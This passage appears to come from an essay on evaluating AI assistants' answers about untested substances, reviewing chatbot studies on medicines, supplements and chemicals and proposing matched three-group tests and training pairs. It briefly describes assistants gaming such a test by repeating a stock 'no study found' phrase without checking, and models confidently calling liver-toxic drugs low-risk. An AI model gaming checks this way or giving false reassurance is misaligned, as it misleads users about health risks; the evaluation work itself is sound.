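However, mentioning only some gaps can mislead readers about the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports that when some false news headlines carried warnings, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked them. Users of an assistant that flags some untested products could similarly assume that it has checked the others.

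In their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified. The effect disappeared, because a missing label no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. An assistant could likewise tell users whenever good studies have tested a product and found no harm. The buyer comparing lunch boxes would then have less reason to assume that a box the assistant doesn't comment on was tested and found safe.

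## Testing an assistant on studied and unstudied substances

A developer who gives an assistant these rules still has to check that it follows them, by asking it about substances that nobody has tested as well as substances that good studies have found safe. Most published tests of assistants leave out untested substances.

### Tests without a "no data" group

Medicines in pregnancy would be a natural place to look for missing data, because researchers have long kept pregnant women out of trials. Cornelison, Axon and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5*, asked the chatbot whether each of 87 medicines was safe to take in pregnancy and compared the answers with UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. They rated 80% of the answers completely safe, but eight (9%) omitted an important situation in which the medicine should be avoided. They excluded medicines for which UpToDate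 had no pregnancy information, so the study can't show what ChatGPT says about those.

The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023) describes a similar choice. Pharmacists took 45 real questions about drugs, dropped six because there was too little literature to answer them, and asked the free version of ChatGPT the other 39. Only ten answers were satisfactory. One of the unsatisfactory answers was that nobody had reported an interaction between the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a blood-pressure medicine, but taking both can lower blood pressure too far.

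Tests on supplements have the same gap. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model* compares nine general models from 2025 or earlier with a specialised system on 26 herbs and supplements, all of which have extensive clinical data. *ChatGPT, alleato del farmacista clinico nella verifica delle herbal-drug interactions* covers only one cancer patient, who took 26 supplements, so it can't give a general error rate for herb–drug interactions.

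There is even less on medicines and breastfeeding. Özer Aslan and Aslan (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Chatbots for Maternal Lactation Support*, asked three chatbots 20 questions, but these were about milk supply. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, rheumatologists rated four assistants' answers on pregnancy and breastfeeding. All four scored well for safety, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave more complete answers than Gemini and Grok.

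Some larger benchmarks start from official records, so they tend to leave out cases where data is missing. *RxSafeBench* (2025) uses a database of 6,725 contraindications and 28,781 drug interactions. If two drugs don't appear together in the database, the combination may be safe, or it may be untested. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) changes one fact about a patient, such as pregnancy, so that the right answer changes too. But it keeps only recommendations that state a verifiable decision.

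For industrial chemicals, researchers have mostly tested assistants with exam questions. *ChEmREF* (2025) has 865 from quizzes on hazardous materials, and *ToxPipe* has 474 from toxicology board exams of 2000 to 2007. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* instead describes using ChatGPT to help set a daily exposure limit for the plasticiser acetyl tributyl citrate. The model's output varied, and the exercise was possible only because toxicologists had studied the substance.

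### Tests that score missing evidence separately

A few tests give missing or unclear evidence its own category. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o whether 30 supplements worked against six diseases. Two physicians sorted both the evidence and the answers into "effective", "uncertain" and "not effective". GPT-4's answers matched the evidence 55.6% of the time, and GPT-4o's matched 58.9% of the time. The study did not test answers about safety.

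*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tests whether models give definite answers about over-the-counter doses when there is too little information to decide, and scores those cases separately. The missing information is presumably about the person taking the medicine, since the medicines have dosing rules.

*Confident but unsupported* (2026) reports the test most similar to the lid case. In June 2026, Shi, Ma and colleagues asked five models how likely each of 47 drugs was to injure the liver. Each model answered three times from memory and three times using a packet of research abstracts. For 38 of the drugs, the packet contained no direct evidence about liver injury.

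| Model | Abstained from memory (38 drugs) | Abstained with the packet (38 drugs) | Gave a definite risk level when the packet had evidence (9 drugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 100% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.3% | 100% | 25.9% |

The models got perfect scores in the third column, but the prompt stated how many direct studies the packet contained and told them not to give a verdict if there were none. The scores therefore show that models can follow this rule, not that they can notice for themselves when direct studies are missing. In a follow-up with DeepSeek and Qwen, however, leaving out the count made little difference.

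The second column isn't quite an error rate either, because the 38 drugs included familiar ones that a model might know about from its training, and a later search found direct evidence on five of them that was missing from the packet. More worryingly, when answering from memory, every model confidently rated as low-risk some drugs that US Food and Drug Administration data link to liver injury. With the packet, four models stopped doing this and Qwen did it once.

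Shi and colleagues scored abstention separately from "low risk", but they defined evidence as missing if it was not in the packet. They therefore treated a drug that nobody has studied the same as a drug whose studies were not in the packet.

### Building a test with three groups

A better test would have three groups of substances: those shown to be hazardous, those with evidence supporting their safety, and those that haven't been assessed. Each entry should pair a substance with one harm.

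Public records can supply the entries. EPA's cancer categories roughly match the three groups, but IARC's Group 3 would be a poor source because it mixes well-tested substances with untested ones.

The groups also have to match in other ways, or an assistant could tell them apart without knowing anything about the research. CROWN-QA handles this by changing only the coverage of the sources within each pair. With real substances, the closest equivalent is to use one substance twice, with a harm that laboratories have studied and a harm that they haven't. Otherwise, the developer can match substances on two features:

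- Name familiarity. The developer can count how often patents and sales catalogues mention each name. Toxicology papers shouldn't count, since tested substances will have more of them.
- Structure. Ideally, each family of chemicals contributes to all three groups. EPA runs a public database of more than 875,000 chemicals, which can help with finding relatives and synonyms.

To check that the groups are well matched, the developer can train a simple program to predict a substance's group from only its structure and the frequency of its name. With three groups of equal size, the program should be right about a third of the time if they are well matched. If it is right 60% of the time, an assistant could also use structure and name frequency to guess the group.

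The developer then sets a date for the record, states it in each question and gives every assistant the same saved copy of the documents. A toxicologist, and ideally a second expert, should check the labels before seeing any answers. When two experts reviewed 24 "low risk" answers in the study by Shi and colleagues, one found no inappropriate reassurance and the other found three cases. The "unassessed" labels need the most care because a single overlooked study makes one wrong.

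Test writers should not select substances on the basis of a model's wrong answers. For *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) had experts write 345 questions, kept 96 that a model had answered badly, and found that 13 models failed about 60% of those. Selecting questions this way is useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate is little guide to how often the models fail on ordinary questions.

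### A worked result

Suppose three assistants take a test with 100 studied substances and 100 unassessed ones. Assistant A is good on studied substances but calls most unassessed ones safe. Assistant B always says "not assessed". Assistant C makes more mistakes than A on studied substances and fewer on unassessed ones.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on "hazard shown" | 90 | 0 | 75 |
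| Right on "safety supported" | 90 | 0 | 75 |
| Right on "unassessed" | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Overall score | 73% | 33% | 73% |
| Unassessed substances called safe | 60 | 0 | 15 |

A and C have the same overall score, but A falsely reassures users about unassessed substances four times as often as C. B never does this, but it fails on every studied substance, including 100 that users should be warned about.

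Equal group sizes also make A look more accurate than it would be in use. Suppose A also calls five of the hazardous substances safe. It then answers "safe" 155 times in the test and is right 90 times, or 58%. If users instead ask about 1,000 substances, of which 800 are unassessed and 100 belong to each of the other two groups, then at the same rates A answers "safe" 575 times and is still right only 90 times, or about 16%.

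I think it's better to report the error rates for each group and let readers apply their own weights than to combine the errors into one weighted score. *Exposing Critical Safety Failures*, a test of LLaMA models on toxicity data, counts a missed hazard five times as heavily as a false alarm. But false alarms can also do serious harm. Han (2025), in *Usefulness and limitations of Chat GPT in getting information on teratogenic drugs*, warns that misinformation about medicines in pregnancy could lead women to end pregnancies unnecessarily.

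### How far to trust the rates

With 100 substances in a group, each rate is fairly rough. The 95% confidence interval for A's 60% runs from about 50% to 69%, and for its 90% from about 83% to 94%. (These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest formula for small samples and extreme rates.) If an assistant called none of the 100 unassessed substances safe, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. Smaller groups give much wider intervals. GPT-5 failed four of the 12 questions about evidence and policy in the women's health benchmark, or 33%, with an interval from 14% to 61%.

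Suppose a new version of A calls 50 of 100 unassessed substances safe, down from 60. If the two versions were tested on different substances, the improvement would be 10 percentage points, give or take about 14, so it could easily be luck. Testing both versions on the same substances can make the comparison more precise. For example, if the new version corrected 14 false "safe" answers and introduced four, the margin of error would be about 8 points.

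Asking about each substance three times gives 300 answers per group, but not 300 independent results. Shi and colleagues averaged the repeats for each drug before calculating their main intervals. Related substances cause a similar problem. If the 100 unassessed substances came from 20 families and A gave the same answer for every substance in a family, the interval around its 60% would widen to about 39–78%.

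### Signs of a false success

An assistant can do well on this test just by learning a stock phrase. All 360 supplement answers that Liu, Okuhara and colleagues collected followed the same template, and 82.5% contained vague wording such as "may help". An assistant could likewise repeat "I found no toxicity study" whether or not it has looked. To check for this, the developer can add a relevant study to the documents and see whether the answer changes. In a similar test, Shi and colleagues added official liver-risk labels to the packets for 32 drugs, and both DeepSeek and Qwen stopped abstaining.

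The assistant's answer may also depend on how the user words the question. In *Enhancing perinatal health patient information through ChatGPT*, rewording questions about pregnancy shifted the median accuracy rating by up to one point on a five-point scale. Some of the open questions in *ToxPipe* ask the model to list a chemical's toxic effects of a certain type, which presupposes that the chemical has some. The developer should ask about each substance neutrally, anxiously ("I'm pregnant and I've been using this for months") and hopefully ("This is fine, isn't it?"). The assistant should give the same account of the research in all three cases, since only the wording of the question has changed.

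An assistant may hedge because a substance's name is obscure rather than because evidence is lacking. When the models in the study by Shi and colleagues answered from memory, they abstained on 8.0% to 49.3% of the recent or little-known drugs, but gave a substantive answer for all ten of the older drugs used as harmless controls. Suppose 80 of the 100 unassessed substances have obscure names, compared with 20 in each of the other groups. An assistant that answers "not assessed" whenever it doesn't recognise a name will get 80 of the unassessed substances right. If half the names in every group were obscure, it would get only 50 right. Even after matching the groups for name familiarity, the developer should compare results for familiar and obscure names within each group.

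Some evidence suggests that assistants can recognise when there is little research on a familiar subject. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* reports that ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet both acknowledged how little research there is on intermittent fasting in chronic kidney disease. But that study covered only one topic, which was a diet rather than a substance.

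Finally, the record may have gone out of date. Suppose laboratories publish studies of five of the 100 unassessed substances in the year after the developer sets the labels. An assistant that searches the web and correctly reports all five will lose five points, while one that repeats the old answer will keep them. Using saved documents avoids this problem but doesn't test whether the assistant can find new research. To test that, the developer needs a second version with live search and up-to-date labels.

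### Matched pairs as training data

Developers can use the same kind of pairs to train an assistant. They choose a substance that good studies have found safe and ask twice, "According to these records, has anyone tested it for liver damage?" The first set of records includes the liver studies, and the second leaves them out. The right answer is "Yes, and they found no damage" for the first set and "These records contain no such test" for the second.

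If the model is rewarded only when both answers are right, a stock phrase earns no reward, as with CROWN-QA's pairs. The words "according to these records" matter because a model might remember the studies that the developer removed. If the question were only "Has anyone tested it?", training would teach the model to deny that real studies exist.

Training and test substances have to come from different chemical families. Regulators often assess related chemicals together, so members of a family tend to have the same label. Otherwise, a model could learn that phthalates are usually hazardous, or that brominated furans usually lack data, and answer based on the family without using the records.

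Splitting the substances at random won't prevent this. With 200 substances in 40 families of five, a random split into 160 for training and 40 for testing would leave, on average, fewer than one test substance in 500 without a relative in the training set. Instead, the developer should put 32 whole families in the training set and eight in the test set. The developer should group the families by chemical structure, not by name, and keep all of a substance's synonyms in the same set. For instance, if the lid's plasticiser is in the test set, neither of its two congeners should be in the training set.

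Eight families are too few for a precise result. The developer can train the model five times from the same starting point, holding out a different eight families each time, so that each of the 40 is a test family once.
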